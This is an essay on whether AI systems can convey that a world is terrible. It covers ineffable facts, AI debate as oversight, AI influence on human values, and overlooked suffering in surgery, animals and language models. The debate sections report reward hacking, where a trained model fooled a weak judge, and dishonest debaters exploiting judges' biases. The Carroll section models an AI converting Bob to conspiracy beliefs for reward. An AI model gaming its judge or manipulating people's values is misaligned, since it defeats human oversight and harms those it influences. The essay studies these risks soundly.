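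Steiner also denies that there are indescribable *heavenworlds*, which would be wonderful but seem weird and bad however carefully we examined them. Some people worry that we might prevent a glorious future because we judged it by our present preferences. Steiner replies that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that make sense to him, perhaps after some abstract thought or with the help of tools whose logic he can follow. If it still seems bad after that, he thinks we probably made a mistake in building it.

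Critics find this overconfident. One of them imagines Alice, who likes fruit but cannot tell whether an apple has a worm in it. She would swap one good apple for two wormy ones, and would think anyone who swapped them back was cheating her. If she later learned about worms, she would have to admit she had been wrong. The critic thinks we should expect to be in Alice's position again and again, and that it is closed-minded to be sure we never will be.

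This is a good reason to be humble about our present judgements, but a friend could explain worms to Alice in a minute. Steiner allows for explanations that take far longer.

A harder objection to answer is that two groups could fully understand each other's explanations and still disagree about which worlds are terrible. Suppose some people come to believe that the imaginary characters in our heads have moral value, and that human minds should therefore be altered so that they cannot create any. Others find this alteration repugnant. Suppose also that the disagreement survives any amount of reflection and comes entirely from a gene with a tiny effect on brain chemistry. If each group populated its own world, each would regard the other's ideal world as hell.

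If a tiny genetic difference can do this, a week of pain presumably can too. The judge's earlier and later selves might differ in the same way as the two groups. Steiner could accept this and say that neither group has missed anything, since each is right about what is good by its own values. The example would then involve a disagreement but no hidden fact. Someone who thinks one group is right about the characters will say the other group lives in a hellworld and cannot be brought to see it.

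Steiner's attitude to heavenworlds could be good policy even if they exist. A world that still looks terrible after years of careful study is much more likely to be terrible than secretly wonderful. An evaluator who rejected every such world would occasionally lose something good but would avoid many disasters. She has no comparable protection against hellworlds that look good, because rejecting every world that looks good would leave her with nothing.

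### Too long to tell, or impossible to tell

"Indescribable" can mean that there is too much to say or that words cannot do the job at all.

The limit on how much information a person can take in is low. A listener who absorbed 50 bits a second, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, would absorb 50 × 3,600 × 8 = 1.44 million bits in an eight-hour day. In ten years of such days, she would absorb about 5.3 billion bits, roughly what fits on a compact disc.

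Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives an example of a fact too long to tell: the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other. There are about 10²⁴ grains, and telling someone just one bit about each, without pause, would take more than 600 trillion years. Hofweber calls such a fact *de facto ineffable*. We could easily state any part of it, and lack only the time and memory to state the whole. A *completely ineffable* fact would be one we could not think or say even with unlimited time and memory.

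The judge's difficulty is a missing experience, not the length of the explanation. "It feels like this" takes a second to say, and ten more years of lectures would not help her understand it, though ten minutes of pain might. Length is a separate obstacle, since even someone who had felt every kind of pain could not take in the positions of 10²⁴ grains of sand. Armstrong's step (1) is about length. A missing experience matters only at step (2), and only if there are things a listener cannot understand without an experience that changes her values. Someone who accepts the argument because people can't listen forever has not yet been given a reason to believe that anything is bad in a way only such an experience could convey.

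Hofweber doesn't count feelings as ineffable facts. When people say that words are not enough to express how happy they are, he thinks "very, very happy" describes the degree of happiness well enough, but words can't give the hearer a sense of what it is like to be that happy. He compares this to how no words may be enough to get someone on the last flight to Raleigh, which is not a failure to describe anything. He also sets aside thoughts that a person can have but not put into words, which some philosophers think include thoughts involving phenomenal concepts. By his standards, the judge can represent the fact that the victims' pain is extreme. Words can't give her a sense of that pain, though, and she may still need it to reach a good verdict.

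He is interested in facts that lie beyond human thought altogether. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and some other creature might be able to represent facts that we can't. Our minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, so it would be lucky if they could represent everything. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press) uses the term *deep ignorance* for cases where we cannot even ask whether something is the case. We will never know whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but this is only regular ignorance because we can ask the question.

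To tell whether a fact is beyond us in principle, he imagines an alien who knows it and has mastered our language. The fact passes his *incommunicability test* if the alien still could not tell it to us. He thinks the most likely reason would be that the fact has a structure our thoughts cannot take. Saying that something has a property is one form of thought, and saying that one thing happened *because* another did is a different one. There may be further forms that human minds do not have.

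If a world were terrible because of such a fact, even the most honest alien could tell us only that it was terrible, not why. This would be an un-summarisable hellworld, at least for someone who thinks value does not derive from us. But part of Hofweber's own theory counts against the possibility of such a world.

Hofweber wonders why we never seem to run into ineffable facts, and answers with an analogy. If the integers could think, but knew only about adding, subtracting and multiplying, they would never suspect that there were fractions, because the result would always be another integer. Yet infinitely many fractions lie between any two integers. Our own thought may be closed in a similar way. When we can represent something, we can generally also represent what caused it and what explains it. Hofweber calls this the *sub-algebra hypothesis*.

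If Hofweber's claim is true, and we can represent the fact that a world is terrible, we should expect to be able to represent the explanation too. A terrible world whose badness had an ineffable explanation would be like two integers that add up to a half. He claims this only for nearly all questions, so there may be exceptions. He also thinks we can go wrong because of ineffable facts when we generalise about the whole of reality. Someone who knew only the integers could be right about every sum of them and still wrong to conclude that all numbers are integers. An evaluator might likewise be right about every evil she considers and wrong to think she knows every kind there is.

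Hofweber then questions whether there are any ineffable facts. His arguments for them assume that there is a domain of facts that exists independently of us, and that we manage to represent some of those facts. He has argued elsewhere that this assumption is false. On the alternative view, a phrase like "that torture hurts" doesn't refer to anything, and "we can represent every fact" sums up all the sentences of the form "we can represent the fact that…" in our own language. Each of those sentences is true, so we can represent every fact. In *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, Filcheva (2017) argues on other grounds that we should not think of what is ineffable for humans in terms of ineffable facts or truths.

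If either of them is right, no world is terrible because of a fact beyond human thought. That would not help the judge, because she was never missing that kind of fact.

### A short reason that someone can check

The problem is more manageable if a world's badness can be explained but the full explanation is too long to give. A comment on Armstrong's post compares a summary to a mathematical proof. On this view, the AI has to find the part of the information about the world that shows the result to be true, but it does not have to be trustworthy.

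Suppose an AI tells the judge that nobody is being tortured in a world of a trillion rooms. She could never look into all of them, but if a second AI knows of a room where someone is being tortured, it only has to give her the room's number, and she can open the door and see.

The same method works for claims about totals. Suppose the first AI claims the rooms contain 3,000 torture victims, and the second says this is wrong. The judge asks the first AI how many victims are in each half of the world. It says 1,000 and 2,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong too, and the second AI points to it. The judge then asks the first AI to divide that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they reach a single room, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, and the judge can count the people in it.

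This is the idea behind *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate the judge has to read. In its *cross-examination*, one debater writes down every step of a long computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads which step was challenged and checks it against the two earlier results it depends on. For a computation with *s* steps, she needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a trillion steps, that is about 43 bits, or less than a second of listening at the rate assumed above.

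They also prove that this holds for hard problems. A judge can settle any question that this kind of debate can settle efficiently by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. So a world could take trillions of years to describe and still be bad for a reason that a person can check in a moment.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited abilities, so the honest one can always find the mistake. A real debater might not, because a dishonest opponent can break its argument into so many difficult parts that the honest debater knows there is an error somewhere but can't locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol to deal with this. Under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

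Experiments with people have found encouraging but modest effects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from a single AI adviser lowered it slightly. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that there have never been supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two more specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

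The accuracy of people who read the debates rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate readers still did only a little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. Combining several people's votes, with some counting for more than others, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Reading debates did not consistently help weaker AI models as judges. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 apparently became less so. Carro and colleagues also had judges deliberate in groups. In groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in diverse groups, which is some weak evidence that the three torture victims in the judge's parliament would keep their view if it were right.

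Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train an AI on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without debate, the AI in training soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the AI learned from the correct answers. But this worked only when the critiques had a length limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

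It is uncertain how well any of this would work with much more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability. In all four, the success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

All these experiments used questions with known answers. The participants could have looked up whether there have been supersonic aircraft, and Kenton and colleagues could check a solution against an answer key, but nobody has an answer key for how bad torture is. Even a perfect debate leaves the judge something to decide for herself. In the trillion-room world, the debaters can direct her to the right door and prove that a man is in agony behind it. If the remaining question is whether his agony is so bad that no number of good lives could make up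 for it, she has to answer from whatever understanding of pain she already had.

The theory of debate takes her answer as given. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that returns 0 or 1 for each question, and the aim is to solve hard problems while consulting the oracle as rarely as possible. If the judge would answer "no" about the man before her week of pain and "yes" afterwards, there are two oracles, and a protocol that works perfectly with either will reach opposite verdicts on the world depending on which it consults. A debater might help a good deal by telling her what the man would give up to make the pain stop, but that is a report of his experience, which she could have got by asking him herself. A dishonest debater could also exploit her ignorance of pain, much as the critic exploited the AI judge's bias toward long answers.

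### An explainer that changes its listener

An oracle also gives the same answer however often anyone consults it. Kenton and colleagues achieved something similar by freezing their AI judge so that training could not alter it. But no one can freeze a human judge, and an AI that spends ten years explaining the world to her may change the values she uses to assess both the world and the AI.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The rule that assigns rewards is normally fixed, but in their version it depends on a person's *cognitive state*, which the AI's actions can change. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best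 according to every cognitive state the person could end up in.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one 100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them breaks even after the second theory and is ahead after the third, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

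Most people will think that the AI has wronged Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The judge's story could be one example. She hates the first day of pain and gives it −100, then becomes convinced that she is learning something of great importance and gives each later day 100. The model has no way to distinguish her case from Bob's, and isn't designed to, because a cognitive state includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The model therefore does not separate learning something from coming to value something new.

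They compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI whose actions affect people's values:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if she approves of it at the end |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in her first values |
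| Natural shifts | The person's as she would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help her develop any better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not affect how she develops | Often the AI can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | The AI is less capable and can still manipulate her |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
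| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach | Often the AI can do nothing |

Serving a person's initial values can lead the person to abandon them, so relying on those values is less safe than it seems. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, but he then finds that he hates it. By his original values, the AI should still keep him working as a poet.

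Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with this objective if the chosen values lead to good results, but someone has to know which values to choose, and the judge has been trying to find that out.

*ParetoUD* is one of their own proposals. It allows the AI to follow a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. Among these plans, the AI looks for one that it could not improve by the standards of one state without making it worse by those of another.

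This rule is attractive because it can keep an AI from building a hellworld without anyone having to explain to the judge what is wrong with it. Suppose an AI is considering building the world with a few thousand torture victims. The judge now rates it at 10, compared with 0 for building nothing, but after her week of pain she would rate it at −100. The plan fails the test, so the AI doesn't build the world. Nobody has to put her through the pain or decide which of her two ratings is right. The AI does have to know how she would rate the world after the week. Carroll and colleagues assume such knowledge throughout, but in practice an AI would have to learn it.

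However, every reachable self has a veto, including those that no one would want to consult. In many of their examples, doing nothing is the only plan that passes, and doing nothing is safe only if things are all right as they are. Suppose the world with the torture victims already exists, and the AI is considering freeing them. Given enough time in the wrong company, the judge could also become someone who enjoys the thought of their suffering. That self would rate freeing them below doing nothing, so the AI would have to leave them where they are.

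## Large-scale suffering that outside observers miss

Before an AI can refuse to build a terrible world, or free the people in one, it has to know that someone there is suffering. Human observers have often failed to recognize suffering. A person who lets it continue may have no evidence of it, may have the evidence and not care, or may know and care but not grasp how bad it is. Only the last of these could involve a fact about value that nobody can convey. If the large cases on record have other explanations, they give premise (4) little support.

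The reader of Armstrong's post who imagined an unnoticed agony attributed it to animals, young children and people who cannot speak or remember. Observers really have overlooked pain in all of these groups.

### Newborns on the operating table

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade in which 77% of newborns having a certain heart operation received only a muscle relaxant, in some cases with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. A muscle relaxant such as curare paralyses the patient without relieving pain, so a baby who felt everything could not cry, grimace or pull away.

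*Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) reviews doctors' reasons for this. Early studies had concluded that a newborn's responses to painful stimuli did not involve the cortex. Many of a newborn's nerve fibres also lack a full coating of myelin, the sheath that speeds up nerve signals, and some doctors took this to mean that the pain system was not yet working. Others thought that a baby with no memories of pain could not interpret it as an adult would. Doctors also feared that strong anaesthetics might harm such small patients.

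Anand and Hickey answer that pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. A lack of myelin only slows the signal, and in a baby the signal has a shorter distance to travel. They also describe studies in which babies' heart rate and blood pressure rose sharply during circumcision without anaesthesia. A local anaesthetic prevented this. In one controlled study, 90% of the circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of the uncircumcised babies.

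The review also draws on trials in which Anand and colleagues tested stronger anaesthesia during surgery. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), 16 premature babies had the heart operation under nitrous oxide and curare, and eight of them also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The other eight had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications after the operation. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988) reports a similar trial of an inhaled anaesthetic in 36 newborns. The babies who received it were more stable during and after surgery, and the paper recommends potent anaesthesia for all newborns unless there is a specific reason against it.

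These trials helped change practice, but they did not show that the babies had been in pain. Anand and Hickey say that none of their evidence settles whether newborns experience pain as older children do. A surgeon who doubted it still had a good reason to use fentanyl, because babies did better with it. He could therefore change his practice without learning how terrible the old one had been.

Most of these doctors lacked evidence. Once a surgeon believed that the baby on his table felt roughly what an older child would feel, he didn't need a week of pain of his own to see that this was very bad. Some doctors may also have lacked concern. Anand and Hickey mention the idea that a painful experience may not matter much if nobody remembers it, and a doctor who believed this could have all the evidence and still operate as before.

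Many adults alive today had such operations, but even they know no more than the rest of us about what the experience was like.

Even after doctors accepted that infants feel pain, it often went untreated. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* reports that an infant in intensive care goes through about ten painful procedures a day, and that staff give specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time. This could reflect a lack of concern, or some doctors may not have had a treatment they trusted. The second explanation is plausible because the paper is the protocol for a trial to find out whether morphine works for such procedures.

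### Patients who will not remember

Adults can also be in pain on the operating table without anyone noticing. An anaesthetist wants the patient to be unconscious, to lie still and to remember nothing, but these effects can occur separately. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes an experiment in which mice lacking one type of receptor were sedated by the anaesthetic etomidate as much as ordinary mice, but the drug no longer impaired their memory. If a drug can act on memory and wakefulness by separate routes, a patient might be awake during surgery and not remember it. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* also distinguishes, in people, between whether an experience occurs, which the depth of anaesthesia determines, and whether a memory of it is stored.

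So a patient could be awake, in pain and paralysed, and wake up later with nothing to report. Asking him afterwards would miss it. The *isolated forearm technique*, which *General Anesthesia* explains, lets him answer at the time:

1. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm, cutting off the blood supply to the forearm.
2. She gives the muscle relaxant, which paralyses the rest of the body but cannot reach that hand.
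3. She asks the patient to squeeze her hand.
4. If he does, she asks him to squeeze twice if he is in pain.

Researchers call a patient who responds in this way *connectedly conscious*, meaning aware of the outside world. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues tested 260 adults at six sites shortly after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of those twelve signalled pain. The researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation.

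Younger patients seemed more likely to respond to commands, so Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues studied 338 people aged 18 to 40 in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022). Of these, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. About half of those who responded indicated pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, though one person recalled the surgery.

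A squeeze might only be a twitch, so Lennertz and colleagues also said something meaningless to the patients. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four did the opposite. This suggests that many of the responders understood what they heard, but that some squeezes were not signs of understanding.

If the rate that Sanders and colleagues found held generally, about 19,000 of every million patients who had a breathing tube inserted under general anaesthesia would signal pain if someone asked them. This figure is based on only five people, so the true number could easily be half or double that. The researchers consider their estimate of connected consciousness conservative, although some earlier studies had suggested rates of up to 37% after a painful stimulus. Lennertz and colleagues tested their patients before surgery began, so the pain they detected was not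 caused by the incision.

Here too, observers lacked evidence, and one unparalysed hand was enough to supply some of it. The anaesthetist can't tell from two squeezes how bad the pain is, because she didn't ask about severity. She could ask the patient to squeeze once for mild pain and five times for the worst imaginable. A heavily drugged patient might miscount, but his pain itself is no harder to convey than anyone else's.

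The researchers stress to the public that the patients remembered nothing. This is reassuring about later nightmares and fear of hospitals. Whether it makes the pain itself less bad is a question about value, and most people's choices suggest that it does not. Few patients would choose a drug that only erases the memory of pain over a slightly more expensive one that prevents the pain.

If the anaesthetist tells the patient after he wakes up that he squeezed twice, the patient has to assess his own pain from a report, much as the judge has to assess the torture victims' pain, though the patient at least has other pains to compare it with.

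### Animals and the problem of intensity

Animals can't squeeze a hand on request, so researchers rely on other signs, which they interpret according to what they already believe. *The fetal pain paradox* criticizes doctors for treating a very premature baby's responses as evidence of pain while dismissing the same responses in a fetus of similar age as reflexes. Some researchers think neither pain nor consciousness is possible before 24 to 28 weeks. They could answer that treating the premature baby for pain is a sensible precaution and doesn't commit anyone to a view about what it feels.

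People have treated animals in a similar way. Nearly everyone concludes that a dog's paw hurts when the dog yelps and licks it, but many people suspect a reflex when a crab rubs a wounded claw. Researchers try to judge animal pain more accurately by combining several kinds of test.

Researchers first look at how an animal responds to an injury. Pulling away is weak evidence of pain, because it can be a reflex that involves no feeling. Guarding a wound for hours, or avoiding the place where the injury happened, is harder to explain as a reflex. Researchers can then give the animal a painkiller and see whether the behaviour stops. They have also found that lame chickens eat more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do.

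Researchers can also test whether the animal weighs the injury against other things it wants. In one experiment, biologists gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs were more likely to leave a type of shell they liked less. A simple reflex would have driven them out of either type at the same rate.

Each test an animal passes makes it less plausible that the animal feels nothing, though passing all of them does not prove that it feels something. The tests are much weaker evidence of how bad the feeling is. The hermit crab's choice shows that avoiding the shock mattered more to it than keeping a poor shell and less than keeping a good one. But nobody knows, in terms a human could use, how much a good shell matters to a crab. The emigrant has a similar problem comparing her present scores with her later ones, although she can at least describe both lives.

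The body's reactions are not a reliable measure of how much someone suffers. Anand and Hickey report that newborns' stress responses to surgery were three to five times as large as adults', though shorter. This does not establish that the babies suffered three to five times as much, because the adults had probably had deeper anaesthesia, and a small body may react more strongly to the same feeling. Comparisons between a hen and a human are even less reliable.

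The uncertainty matters because so many animals are involved. If 20 billion chickens a year each spend a week in pain, and a chicken's week is a hundredth as bad as a human's would be, the total is as bad as 200 million people in pain for a week. If a chicken's week is a hundred-thousandth as bad, the total is as bad as 200,000 people in pain for a week. An evaluator could agree with biologists about what chickens do and still not know whether this is one of the worst things in the world.

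Many people who eat pigs and cows don't doubt that these animals can suffer, so the most common problem is probably a lack of concern. With crabs and insects, people also lack evidence of any suffering. For every species, people have a poor grasp of how bad the suffering is.

This last gap may just be more missing evidence, though it looks like the one that the argument about hidden value facts needs. If somebody found out that a lame chicken's pain is about as bad as a human's sprained ankle, they could tell us in one sentence. A hen might instead suffer in a way that resembles nothing a human feels. No sentence could then convey how bad her suffering is, but no human could experience it either, so the question of whether the experience would change a person's values would not arise.

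### Simulated people and language models

Armstrong's example of a hellworld contains simulated people under torture. One reader replied that such a world should be fairly easy to recognise, because with a reasonable definition of suffering we can check whether the world contains a lot of it without first working out all our values. Another commenter pointed out that checking may be impossible if a superintelligent AI has deliberately hidden the suffering. The first reader accepted this and maintained only that finding suffering is easier than working out all our values.

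If the simulated people are like us, outsiders miss their suffering because they lack evidence of it. A faithful copy of a person being tortured would scream and beg, and if she is conscious, anyone who found her among the computations could understand what was wrong. Outsiders could likewise understand the suffering of the tortured man behind one of a trillion doors if they found him.

Existing language models produce plenty of statements about feelings, but nobody knows whether the models feel anything. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers often regard people's reports of their own experiences as the best available evidence of consciousness, despite the errors in those reports. The usual assumption is that people look inward and describe what they find. But a language model learns from human writing that includes countless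 descriptions of pain, and it could produce another one without being in pain. Similarly, the judge could learn from her files to wince and cry out at the right moments, and a stranger would believe that she was in pain.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) takes the sceptical side, arguing that a model's statements about itself are strong evidence of where those statements came from, and that language models behave as they do because people told them to. It also warns that people will rely too heavily on such statements because they are the easiest evidence to collect.

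Training can also produce denials. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which covers 115 models, points out that a model trained to deny having experiences will deny them whether or not it has any. It cites Ethan Perez and Robert Long, who recognized that this makes a model's reports useless as evidence either way. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) examined the models' internal activity for signs that their denials were insincere and found no clear ones. This is some evidence about whether the models represent themselves as sentient, but a system could represent itself wrongly.

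A more promising method is to test reports about internal states that researchers can check. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* discusses two examples. In the first, a model described how it had written a poem, but it was probably imitating what human writers say. In the second, a model correctly worked out its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The paper counts the second example as a minimal form of introspection, presumably without any experience.

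*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by interfering with the model. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, inserted it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about a fifth of the time. So some reports do depend on what happens inside the model, though noticing an inserted concept doesn't show that the model feels anything. The paper calls these abilities "highly limited and context-dependent" and advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from them.

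Other researchers have borrowed a method from the study of animals and looked at models' choices as well as their words. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose when the choice has drawbacks. The two often agreed, but some answers changed when the researchers reworded the questions. The researchers remain unsure whether they measured welfare at all. Agreement is also weaker evidence in a model than it would be in a crab, because the same training shaped both the model's words and its choices.

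According to *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published research on the welfare of its Claude 4 models and has given two of its models a way to end abusive conversations. *Who Put the I in AI?* adds that the company has committed to keeping a copy of each model it retires and to interviewing the model beforehand to record its preferences. These measures take little effort, so they could be reasonable precautions even if the models' statements are very poor evidence about their welfare. An obvious weakness of the interviews as evidence is that the company conducting them also trained the models, and could have trained them to sound contented or distressed.

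People lack evidence that present systems contain anyone who could suffer. If some do, observers may be missing a great deal of suffering and may have no idea how bad it is.

### Two questions, four possibilities

The table sorts these cases by whether observers have detected the suffering and whether they could grasp roughly how bad it is once they knew about it.

| | Badness graspable | Badness not graspable |
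|---|---|---|
| Suffering detected | Surgery on newborns after the trials; patients who signal pain with an isolated forearm; much of the pain of familiar animals | No clear documented case; extreme torture and the pain of very unfamiliar animals come closest |
| Suffering undetected | Surgery on newborns before the trials; awake patients whom nobody tests; hidden simulations of people like us | Possibly artificial minds very unlike ours, if any of them suffer |

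Some of these placements are debatable. The entry "Much of the pain of familiar animals" depends on a dog's broken leg being bad in roughly the way a person's is, which is plausible but unproven. Nobody could document a case for the bottom right-hand cell, because documenting it would mean detecting the suffering.

The argument about hidden value facts mainly concerns the top right-hand cell. The judge knows about the torture victims but can't tell how bad their suffering is. Extreme torture is the best candidate for a real case, since outsiders know that it happens and the empathy gap experiments suggest that they underestimate how bad it is. But outsiders who learn of this bias can at least partly allow for it, and most of them, unlike the judge, have felt severe pain.

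To document a case, researchers would have to show that outsiders still misjudge torture even after reading the best available reports and being told how far off people's judgments usually are. They would also need a way to determine the right verdict without relying on the survivors' changed values. Nobody has done this for torture, and torturing people to study it would be unethical. The empty cell is therefore only weak evidence that no such case exists.
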